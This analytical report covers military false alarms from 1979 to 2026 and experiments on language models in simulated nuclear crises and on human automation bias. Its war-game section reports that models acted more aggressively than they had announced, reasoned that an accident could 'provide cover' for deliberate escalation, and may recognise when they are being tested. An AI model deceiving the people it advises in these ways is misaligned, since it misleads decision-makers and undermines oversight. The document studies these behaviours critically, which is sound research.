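AI's effect on the total risk also depends on how many experiments it makes possible. If one experiment in a million led to an escape, a laboratory that ran 1,000 a year would expect one escape every 1,000 years. Robots that ran 100,000 a year at the same escape rate would cause one every ten years. Running more experiments therefore raises the total risk unless the escape rate falls at least as fast as the number of experiments rises. Automation could lower the rate, since robots can't be infected, but it also removes the technician who might notice that something looks wrong.

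Biology has one advantage over missile warning because most of the work can wait. A laboratory can freeze a sample or hold a DNA order for a week while someone checks it, so it can tolerate safeguards that raise many false alarms. Perrow would call such work loosely coupled. That changes once a person is infected, because people with some diseases infect others before they feel ill, and by then no one can undo the spread.

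## False alarms and automation failures in military systems

Few states have published figures on how often their warning systems go wrong. The best figures are American and cover 1979 and 1980, when a series of false missile alarms led Congress to investigate. Those alarms, a Soviet one in 1983, the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 and an intelligence error in 2026 show how a fault can spread through a military organisation and what may stop it. Only the 2026 error involved a modern AI model, but the older cases are still useful for considering whether the safeguards that worked then would work again if AI assessed the threats.

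### How often the American system raised an alarm

In 1980 the joint American and Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) used its post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado to collect data from all the American warning satellites and radars. It sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup command post in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

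When the data looked threatening or odd, duty officers at the four posts held a conference call known as a missile display conference. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, and crews began protective steps such as preparing command aircraft for take-off. The last level, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the alarms and counted the calls in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

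| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers held about seven display conferences a day, or about 960 for every threat assessment conference. Some of the routine ones dealt only with changes to the sensors. Many others arose because the satellites detected burning rocket motors by their infrared signature, and other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar.

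Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with a sensor detecting a real object. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon rang Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as training. Odom noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

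False data from NORAD's own computers, not anything in the sky, led to the conferences of November 1979 and June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that a computer or a piece of communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. Half of the most serious alarms came from this part of the system, but nobody had kept records of its faults before June 1980. An AI model that merged or summarised sensor data would sit in the same place, between the sensors and the people.

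### Exercise data in a live computer, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, someone at NORAD fed data simulating a large Soviet attack into a computer running live missile warning. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, describes this as a failure of procedure. NORAD was developing and testing software on the same system it used to watch for real missiles.

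The false attack warning went out because the system distributed its results automatically. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that the simulated data spread widely through the nuclear command network. The president's airborne command post took off without the president.

Officers stopped the alarm by checking the computer's warning against other sources. Within minutes, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, they had looked at the raw satellite data and checked with the radar sites, and neither showed an attack. Fairly calm relations with Moscow also helped by making people sceptical from the start, but officers can't count on that in a crisis.

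Lin's claim that an AI system would almost certainly have reported a real attack depends on where the system got its data. The exercise data entered the computer that processed the sensor reports, but not the sensors themselves, which continued to show no attack. An AI model that received only the processed feed would have received data showing a complete and consistent attack, as Lin says. A model also connected directly to the satellites and radars could have reported the contradiction, perhaps sooner than a person with a telephone. Lin also does not mention that developers would probably train a model on simulated attacks much like the one on the tape, so the tape might resemble the training examples more closely than a real attack would.

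NORAD responded by building a separate test centre in Colorado Springs for $16 million, so that engineers no longer tested software on the live system. GAO expected this to prevent a repeat. The same precaution applies to AI models, which developers have to test far more often than 1979 software.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check its lines to them. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. In late May 1980, a chip that GAO later priced at 46 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. The chip was in the equipment that formatted outgoing messages after the analysis was complete. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own staff saw nothing wrong.

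Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear weapons, used declassified documents to reconstruct the timing on his website, Russian Nuclear Forces (2023). On 28 May the display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the one in Maryland showed 9,000, but nobody called a conference. Stray twos do not explain the figure of 9,000.

At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, SAC's duty controller had ordered the bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, as his instructions required on any indication of attack. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2.37, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference and ten minutes later raised it to a threat assessment conference,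 and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. SAC ended its alert at 2.58.

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The officers had three grounds for this:

- No satellite or radar had detected a missile.
- The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- The command posts were seeing different numbers.

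They could check the sensors because the satellites and the radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four posts, as well as through NORAD.

The alert then went on for half an hour, which is harder to explain. Hart and Goldwater accept that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this much too generous because, according to one declassified account, NORAD had already judged the information false. He thinks the officers were following checklists that didn't cover what to do when nobody trusted the display. His explanation is more persuasive, because a conference called to confirm that there was no threat would be unlikely to send a command aircraft into the air.

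Three days later, NORAD was running the same equipment in the same configuration to find the fault when the false missiles reappeared, and SAC sent its crews to start their engines again. Engineers had changed the software after 3 June so that it would recognise a repeat, but the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defence secretary to President Carter, reports that the change did not immediately identify the new error. Developers who patch an AI model after a bad output face a similar problem, because the next error may be close to the old one but not identical.

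Two of the officers' three grounds depended on the faulty chip producing obvious nonsense. A language model that summarised the same messages might turn them into a plausible account of an attack in several waves and leave out that the command posts disagreed. Podvig asks readers to imagine that, instead of numbers, the officers had seen an assessment written by a sophisticated AI system. A call to NORAD might then not have helped, because its staff might not have known how the system reached its assessment.

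Officers could still check a warning against the sensors, provided they still received the direct feeds. After June 1980, the Air Force strengthened this check by requiring SAC's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare the direct data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers. NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages, stopped using blank attack warnings as line tests, and added programs that traced each message to confirm that its output matched its input. These programs were a useful form of automation because they compared two things that should agree and left decisions about an attack to people.

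### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

In the first hour of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow when the Oko satellite system falsely reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the high tension at the time, when the United States was openly planning to put new missiles in Europe.

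The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds and the system classified the glare as rocket exhaust. This requires an unusual alignment of the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields. The error is a clear case of distribution shift in a system that had no machine learning. Oko had been in service for less than a year, and Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) notes that the Soviet Union began using it before it was fully ready.

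Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that it showed too few missiles. He expected a real American attack to be a barrage meant to cripple the country. He also distrusted the satellites. The ground radars, which would have picked up the missiles minutes later, detected nothing.

Petrov's distrust came from his unusual knowledge of Oko's software. He was a software engineer and the deputy head of a department of combat algorithms, and he spent most of his time tuning the system. He later recalled that the computer had rated the alarm's reliability at its highest level, but his knowledge put him in a position to ignore the rating. Most duty officers would not have known the software's weaknesses so well, and few could know a current AI model in the same way.

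His other reason would be easier to keep, because anyone, including an AI model, can notice that five missiles would be a strange first strike. But it rested on a belief about American strategy rather than a measurement, and it would have misled him if an attack had begun with a few missiles aimed at command posts. The radars provided the best evidence, but it came last because missiles have to rise above the horizon before radar can detect them.

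Podvig thinks it unlikely that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war, although many popular accounts credit him with preventing one. The story depends heavily on Petrov's own recollections. The alarm and its likely cause are better established than any claim about what the Soviet leadership would have done.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the nuclear false alarms, people had some minutes to think, and no one launched missiles. American soldiers operating the Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 Iraq war had less time and a weapon ready to fire. Patriot uses radar and software to detect and classify aircraft and missiles. Its crew can approve each shot or set the system to fire automatically unless someone stops it.

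On 23 March 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the jet appeared to be flying straight at the battery. The classification rules were very broad because they had to cover many kinds of missile from around the world. The jet's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably lost power. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they lacked a direct link to the wider air picture because the battery's own communications equipment had not arrived from the United States.

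The operators accepted the software's misclassification of the jet and fired. The board found that their training had focused on recognising threats rather than identifying false alarms. It also thought that if they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently without meaning them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as they were ready. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot system, and hit it. No one was hurt.

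A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, which gave the radars millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could produce a few deaths. Patriot units fired at only nine Iraqi missiles in the same war, so with the two friendly jets included, about one target in five or six was friendly.

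Patriot's classifier followed written rules. A machine-learning model with access to more of an aircraft's flight history might well have classified the Tornado correctly. That would have removed one cause, but the missing radio link, the dead transponder and the one-sided training would have remained. A crew that trusted a more accurate classifier might also have been even slower to question it.

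Commanders had reasons for wanting speed. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. GAO traced the failure to a small rounding error in the system's clock, which built up over about 100 hours of continuous running until the radar searched in the wrong place. A crew that waits for certainty can lose its own people, so keeping a human in the loop is not enough by itself to make this kind of weapon safe.

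### The Chinese ship report of 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report wrongly placed nuclear weapon components on a Chinese ship and nearly led American forces to board it in the Middle East. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) made the story public on 18 September. Ynetnews retells it in full.

The error began with intelligence from Special Operations Command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined this with public sources and intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up the finding as a standard report. This may have done as much harm as the misidentification, because officers had no reason to suspect from the format that a chatbot had supplied the central claim.

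Aircraft were already in the air when officials called off the boarding, after reviewing the report more closely and learning how the analyst had produced it. No public account explains what prompted the review. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at Special Operations Command with the discovery, but this looks like a misreading of CNN, since the other retellings credit officials who reviewed the report.

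In 2026, as in 1979 and 1980, the safeguard that worked was someone checking the evidence behind a processed result, though this time the check came very late. It also seems to have depended on somebody's judgement, because American officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. The officials had time to check because a boarding takes time to organise, whereas an officer assessing a missile alarm might have had ten minutes.

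The evidence for this is thin. CNN relied on four unnamed sources, two who described the boarding party and two who described the aircraft. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had not immediately responded either. By the end of September, officials had not publicly confirmed or denied the account, and no inquiry had been announced.

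CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. A former official told CNN, in a remark quoted by the Hindustan Times, that the type of chatbot may matter little because the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. The unknown cargo matters more, because it leaves open whether the chatbot invented the nuclear link, misread an ambiguous entry for equipment with civilian and military uses, or repeated an error in the intercepts. Each fault would need a different remedy, and only the first is clearly a hallucination.

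The incident also involved no nuclear weapon system, though some coverage has blurred this. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* has "nuclear arms on board" in its headline, while CNN's sources spoke of components for a weapons programme. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, criticises politicians and the technology industry for worrying about rogue AI while largely ignoring an error made under direct human supervision. That criticism is reasonable, but his suggestion that the incident could have led to human extinction is much weaker, because that outcome would have required China to respond with force and both governments to then let the fighting grow into a nuclear war.

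### What near misses can show

Near misses are good evidence that a particular kind of failure could lead to disaster. Before 1980, few people would have listed a line-testing message among the possible causes of a nuclear alert. Engineers can fix such a problem once they know of it, as NORAD did. But records of near misses cannot be used to estimate a reliable failure rate, for AI or for anything else.

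The records are incomplete in ways that no one can correct for. A single faulty chip caused three American false alarms in 1980, but the senators' public report covers those of 3 and 6 June and does not mention the first, on 28 May. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* explains that the May alarm stayed secret until the government declassified the defence secretary's memo decades later. The Soviet Union published nothing like the American reports, and its 1983 alarm became widely known only in the 1990s. The number of known incidents in each country therefore depends partly on how open its government is, and does not show that American systems fail most often.

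Even official bodies with access to the records disagree about which events to count. GAO lists five threat assessment conferences for 1979 and 1980, including one on 6 June, while Senators Hart and Goldwater list four. The senators are probably right, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written on 6 June, states that officers kept that day's alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference.

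The accounts disagree more seriously about how close the false alarms came to causing a war. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980, since only people could order any action and they had judged correctly. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both were describing aircraft that had started their engines on runways, but the senators focused on the many decisions still required before an attack, and GAO on how far the failure of a cheap chip had already advanced the response.

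The systems also keep changing. Routine display conferences were nearly three times as frequent in the first half of 1980 as in 1979, so the rate from either period would have been a poor estimate for the other. NORAD's repairs made the old counts less relevant again, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of the 1985 testimony, reports that false events were still occurring.

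Estimating the probability of catastrophe from alarms requires knowing how often the remaining safeguards fail once a serious alarm has begun. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is a rate of between two and three a year, but because none of them led to a launch, they provide almost no information about how often those safeguards fail. The decades without an accidental launch put only an upper limit on the risk.

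AI errors of this kind have barely been counted. The Indian Express article *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that, according to one of CNN's sources, similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since analysts began using these tools. If that is true, the Chinese ship is the case that reached reporters, and perhaps nobody in the American government knows how many others there were. Colleagues may have caught most of them within the hour, but some may still be recorded as fact in intelligence files.

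## Experiments with language models and people in simulated crises

The Chinese ship report required both a chatbot to produce a false finding and people to pass it on. No intelligence agency publishes how often either failure happens, but researchers can cause both in experiments and count the results. War games between language models show which actions a model selects in a crisis. Experiments that give volunteers wrong advice show how often people fail to catch it. A high failure rate in one kind of experiment does not imply a high rate in the other, and an accident would usually require both a model error and a person who fails to catch it.

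### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne loosely modelled the two states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has more and better nuclear weapons. State Beta has a much larger army and a leader described in the briefing as unpredictable.

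In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

The actions came from an "escalation ladder" of 30 options, which Payne adapted from one that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Each option has a number, but the models received only the descriptions.

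| Hidden value | Options | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions | From complete surrender to symbolic restraint |
| 0 | Return to Start Line | All forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven non-nuclear steps | From formal protests to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear warnings | An announcement, a deployment, a test explosion, a direct threat |
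| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | A tactical strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | Two larger nuclear attacks | A strike on a base in the enemy's homeland, or several tactical strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Two strategic threats | Targeting major cities, or preparing a final strike |
| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | An attack on the capital and population centres |

No model made a concession in any of the 21 games. The eight options below zero went unused, and the mildest action any model chose, returning to the start line, made up about 7 per cent of all actions. Models de-escalated only by using less force.

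### What the 95 per cent figure refers to

Payne's paper uses its most quoted figure, 95 per cent, for two different results. One passage gives it as the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. A later passage gives it as the share with tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller weapons against military targets. Each works out at 20 of 21 games. In the one game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond signalling. News reports have disagreed about the figure, with some saying that 95 per cent of games involved tactical nuclear weapons and others that 95 per cent involved only signalling.

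The figure for tactical use may also include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. It covers every choice valued at 450 or more, including the two strategic threats at 850 and 950, so a game could count as nuclear use because of a threat alone. Payne mentions three strategic threats that earned little in the scoring because neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon, but he does not say whether either side used one later in those games. A safer claim is that in 20 of the 21 games at least one side used nuclear weapons or threatened the other's cities with them.

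Claude crossed the 450 line in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full nuclear war, the top of the ladder, was much rarer. Models reached it three times, and only one of those was by choice, in a game played by Gemini.

If one more of the 21 games had been quiet, the headline figure would have been 90 per cent instead of 95. Payne accepts that a sample this small can show major patterns but cannot support statistical confidence in every finding. He also expected newer models to replace the three he tested, and they have since done so.

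### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline between turn 12 and turn 20, when the side with more territory would win. In eleven of these twelve, one side won outright by building a large enough lead, and half of the twelve ended well before the deadline.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, and its median peak on the ladder was 175, the rung for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and its median peak was 900. It launched a limited strike in the last turn of a race for mineral deposits. Its stated reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

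Payne concludes that time pressure is a critical variable for AI behaviour in general, but his averages suggest that it mostly affected one model. With a deadline, GPT-5.2's mean action rose from 78 to 200 on the hidden scale, while Claude's rose only from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180.

The deadline also may not have caused the change, because the games with deadlines used different stories from those without. In two of these stories, the models faced a nuclear first strike or the overthrow of their government, which could make a leader more aggressive with or without a time limit. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two influences, but argues that the deadline is the more likely cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. An appendix mentions early rounds of the first-strike story without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back.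 Those rounds would be a much better comparison, but the paper's list of the 21 games doesn't include them.

Even if the cause is uncertain, the result is useful to testers. A tester who had seen only GPT-5.2's open-ended games would have called it restrained, perhaps too restrained. Similarly, a tester who had seen Claude only in minor disputes would have called it honest, because at low levels of the ladder its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. In the middle range it did something more aggressive than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases, and near the top in 60 per cent.

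### Accidents inside the game

Payne also built malfunctions into the game. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear signalling level or above, the program might replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. The chance of this was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. Only the side whose action was replaced knew that the escalation was accidental.

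Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, mainly because of the risks Payne chose for the game. With a 5 per cent risk each time, a game with 30 nuclear-level actions has about a 79 per cent chance of at least one accident. The 86 per cent is therefore not evidence of how often real command systems fail.

GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war, but it got there twice by accident. Some of the paper's footnotes describe this as its choice, but the main text clearly attributes both cases to the accident rule, which moved an action further up the escalation ladder. In one game, GPT-5.2 had chosen the final nuclear warning, one rung from the top, so even the smallest possible accident was enough. In the other, it had ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident of three rungs turned them into an attack on cities. A player who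 sincerely intends to stop just short of catastrophe can therefore still cause one if a malfunction escalates the chosen action.

The models could have announced publicly that an escalation was unintended, but some reasoned that silence could be useful. In several games, Claude reasoned that its own accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear deployment, because the opponent would see both as parts of one plan. GPT-5.2 and Gemini also considered using an accident to look more reckless than they were. An adviser that reasoned this way after a real malfunction would steer a leader away from a call to the other side that might end the crisis.

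After a move valued at 450 or more, the opponent de-escalated only 18 per cent of the time by one of the paper's counts and 14 per cent by another.

### Earlier war games and the effect of wording

Payne's tournament followed two studies from 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five models run eight fictional countries at once. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, often through arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

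*Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed considerably at a general level but differed greatly over particular actions. These results are more mixed than Payne's summary that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models also made much the same choices whether the instructions described the human players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which suggests that models may be poor at predicting how a particular enemy would act.

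These studies measured how aggressive a model is on average, but consistency may matter more for a tool that gives advice. Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Lamparth examined this later in 2024, in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They asked five models for written recommendations in a war game, repeated the question, and used software to score how far the answers differed in meaning. All five models' recommendations differed in substance between runs. Removing the countries' names did not eliminate the inconsistency.

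Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, which could explain the differences in their advice. To check, the researchers turned the randomness off and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than the randomness had.

A crisis may have several reasonable responses, so inconsistent advice is not always bad, and the score does not show which answer was better. But an officer who asks only once cannot tell that a different phrasing would have produced a different answer. The staff member who types the question could influence the decision by how they word it, without knowing it. All five models are at least two years old, so the size of the effect may well have changed.

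### Whether the game produces the escalation

Payne's scenarios push the models towards using nuclear weapons. The first-strike story contains the sentence "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and the story about the overthrow of the government ends with a statement to the leader that "all options must be considered". Even the open-ended games include a warning that backing down will make allies defect or rivals bolder.

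The scoring also rewards escalation. The side that picks the higher rung gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. Both sides lose forces as the fighting intensifies, but the rules Payne describes deduct nothing for civilian deaths. A player who stays on a low rung while the opponent climbs will steadily lose territory, as GPT-5.2 did in its open-ended games. Those losses are at least partly a consequence of how Payne awarded territory, though he treats them as a sign that restraint invites exploitation.

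Payne answers a narrower version of this criticism, that Cold War details may have led the models to imitate the Cold War. He argues that models need a recognisable setting to apply what they know. Each model also played both states and kept its own style in both. Most convincingly, he points out that the same briefings led to very different behaviour. In the scenario about alliances, the game between Claude and Gemini reached strategic threats within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 playing against itself stayed at signalling for 40 turns.

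This shows that the prompts did not fully determine the outcome, but they may still have affected it, because a prompt could make every model more aggressive and still leave differences between them. A better test would give the same models the same crisis with neutral wording and a heavy penalty for nuclear use. If they still made no concessions, the design of the game would be a much less likely explanation.

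A related objection is that the models knew they were playing. State Alpha and State Beta do not exist, and a model can work that out as easily as a person can. Payne himself calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance. A model that recognises a war game may just try to win it, as people do when they sacrifice cities in a board game.

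The objection weakens any claim that these models would recommend nuclear strikes to a real government 95 per cent of the time, but it is only partly reassuring. A report from a real crisis would look much like a war-game prompt, and armed forces hold exercises that look like real crises. A model that behaves well only when it believes the situation is real could fail badly if it mistook a real attack for an exercise, the reverse of what happened at NORAD in 1979.

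### How often people accept bad advice

Automation bias is easier to study than nuclear strategy because researchers can set tasks with a right answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy.

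After answering, respondents usually received a recommendation and could change their answers. The survey randomly described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was also randomly right or wrong. Some rounds had no advice, for comparison.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a case of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. Describing the AI as well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

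These differences are modest, and switching is not the same as automation bias, because people who drop a wrong answer for the AI's correct one also count as switchers. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and no hidden features, participants got only 53 per cent right, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have good reason to listen to almost any adviser. The study is therefore better evidence about who relies on AI than about how often that reliance does harm.

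### Whether soldiers would do better

One objection is that volunteers in an online survey are not officers. Horowitz and Kahn replied that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and they saw no reason to expect the public to perform differently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

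The cadets did better, which suggests that the earlier assumption was wrong. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier AI-assisted rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures understate the danger because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent.

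The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, with 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent, so they may have resisted bad advice because they knew the answer. The difference in resisting bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, the cadets' result is based on only 20 errors.

The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, which it treats as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust correct advice from a machine. Algorithm aversion can be as deadly as automation bias. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes disregarded correct information from their own combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

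But the 45 per cent is probably much too high. The paper describes its total as counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. However, 702 people played five easier rounds each, and four-ninths of all rounds had AI advice, so about 1,560 of the easier rounds would have had it. The paper's total for the public is 1,592, so it seems to include every round with AI advice. If so, many of the people who "rejected" correct advice had already answered correctly, and the AI had agreed with them. The 8 and 18 per cent would also be too low as estimates of how often wrong advice leads someone to abandon a right answer, since some participants were already wrong when the AI agreed with them.

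Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the matched civilians hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in this experiment the supposedly tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. Soldiers who pay attention to test results are safer if the tests are good, but more exposed if someone wrongly certifies a system.

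Cadets are not serving officers either, and these volunteered for a small amount of course credit. The public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made chatbots familiar, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of AI, and that most people's understanding of AI had probably changed little. They tentatively attribute the cadets' better results to military education and training in AI, but the study can't separate the effect of training from the effect of who gets into West Point.

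Training can also make people trust software too much. The Patriot crews of 2003 were serving soldiers whose training had taught them to trust the software. Kahn and colleagues similarly warn that standing procedures could require staff to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. A survey of individuals would miss that kind of failure because the mistake would be in the orders.

### A study of threats, not of errors

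*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also cited as *Out of the Loop Again*, sometimes appears alongside these experiments as evidence about human control. It reports the Estonia experiment, which measured whether British politicians and citizens found a nuclear threat more believable when a machine would carry it out. No participant had to judge an AI system's output, so the study cannot show how often people catch errors.

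Its one finding about accidents is that members of the public, but not members of parliament, thought an automated system was significantly more likely to use nuclear weapons by mistake than one under human control. The gap may reflect politicians' better knowledge of the technology or their lack of interest in it, but it is awkward either way because politicians are closer to the decisions.

Schwartz and Horowitz also tested vague threats that did not mention nuclear weapons. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones, with or without automation. The extra effect of automation appeared in all three samples, one of politicians and two of the public, but not consistently on every measure. This inconsistency makes the earlier figures of 13 per cent for citizens and 9 per cent for politicians less reliable than they look on their own.

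### From a model's choice to an officer's decision

Payne defends research on how large language models (LLMs) behave in simulated crises, even though he writes that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". Armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, and he expects it to influence how they choose targets and assess escalation. He also wants to use models as cheap substitutes for human players in war games, once researchers know where the two differ.

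That defence is reasonable, but it changes what his results can show. Payne's models had to choose a single action each turn. A model advising a commander would more often list several options, and the commander might never ask it to choose one. The tournament does not show whether a nuclear strike would appear on such a list, or how prominently. The models' complete lack of concessions is probably the more relevant warning, because a tired commander may not think of an option that is missing from the list.

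Multiplying the rate at which models escalate by the rate at which people accept wrong advice would give a meaningless result, because the two kinds of experiment are too different. People in the aircraft surveys could easily check advice about an aircraft's tail against the picture, but nobody can look up whether an enemy is bluffing. Payne's models also produced pages of fluent argument for their choices, whereas the advice in the aircraft surveys was only a one-word identification.

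In both aircraft surveys, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so they had a judgement of their own to defend. An officer who first learns of a possible attack from an AI summary has no earlier judgement. The surveys also could not record errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. For both reasons, the error rate in a real command post could be well above the cadets' 8 per cent, even if the officers there were better trained.

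## Laboratory accidents and trials of AI in biology

Biology has a long record of real emergencies, while researchers who study nuclear crises have to invent them. Pathogens have escaped from laboratories many times and have sometimes killed people. None of the well-documented cases involved AI, but they show which safeguards fail in practice. A few recent trials show what kinds of mistakes AI makes when it plans experiments, designs proteins or checks DNA orders.

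### Three escapes and the safeguards that failed

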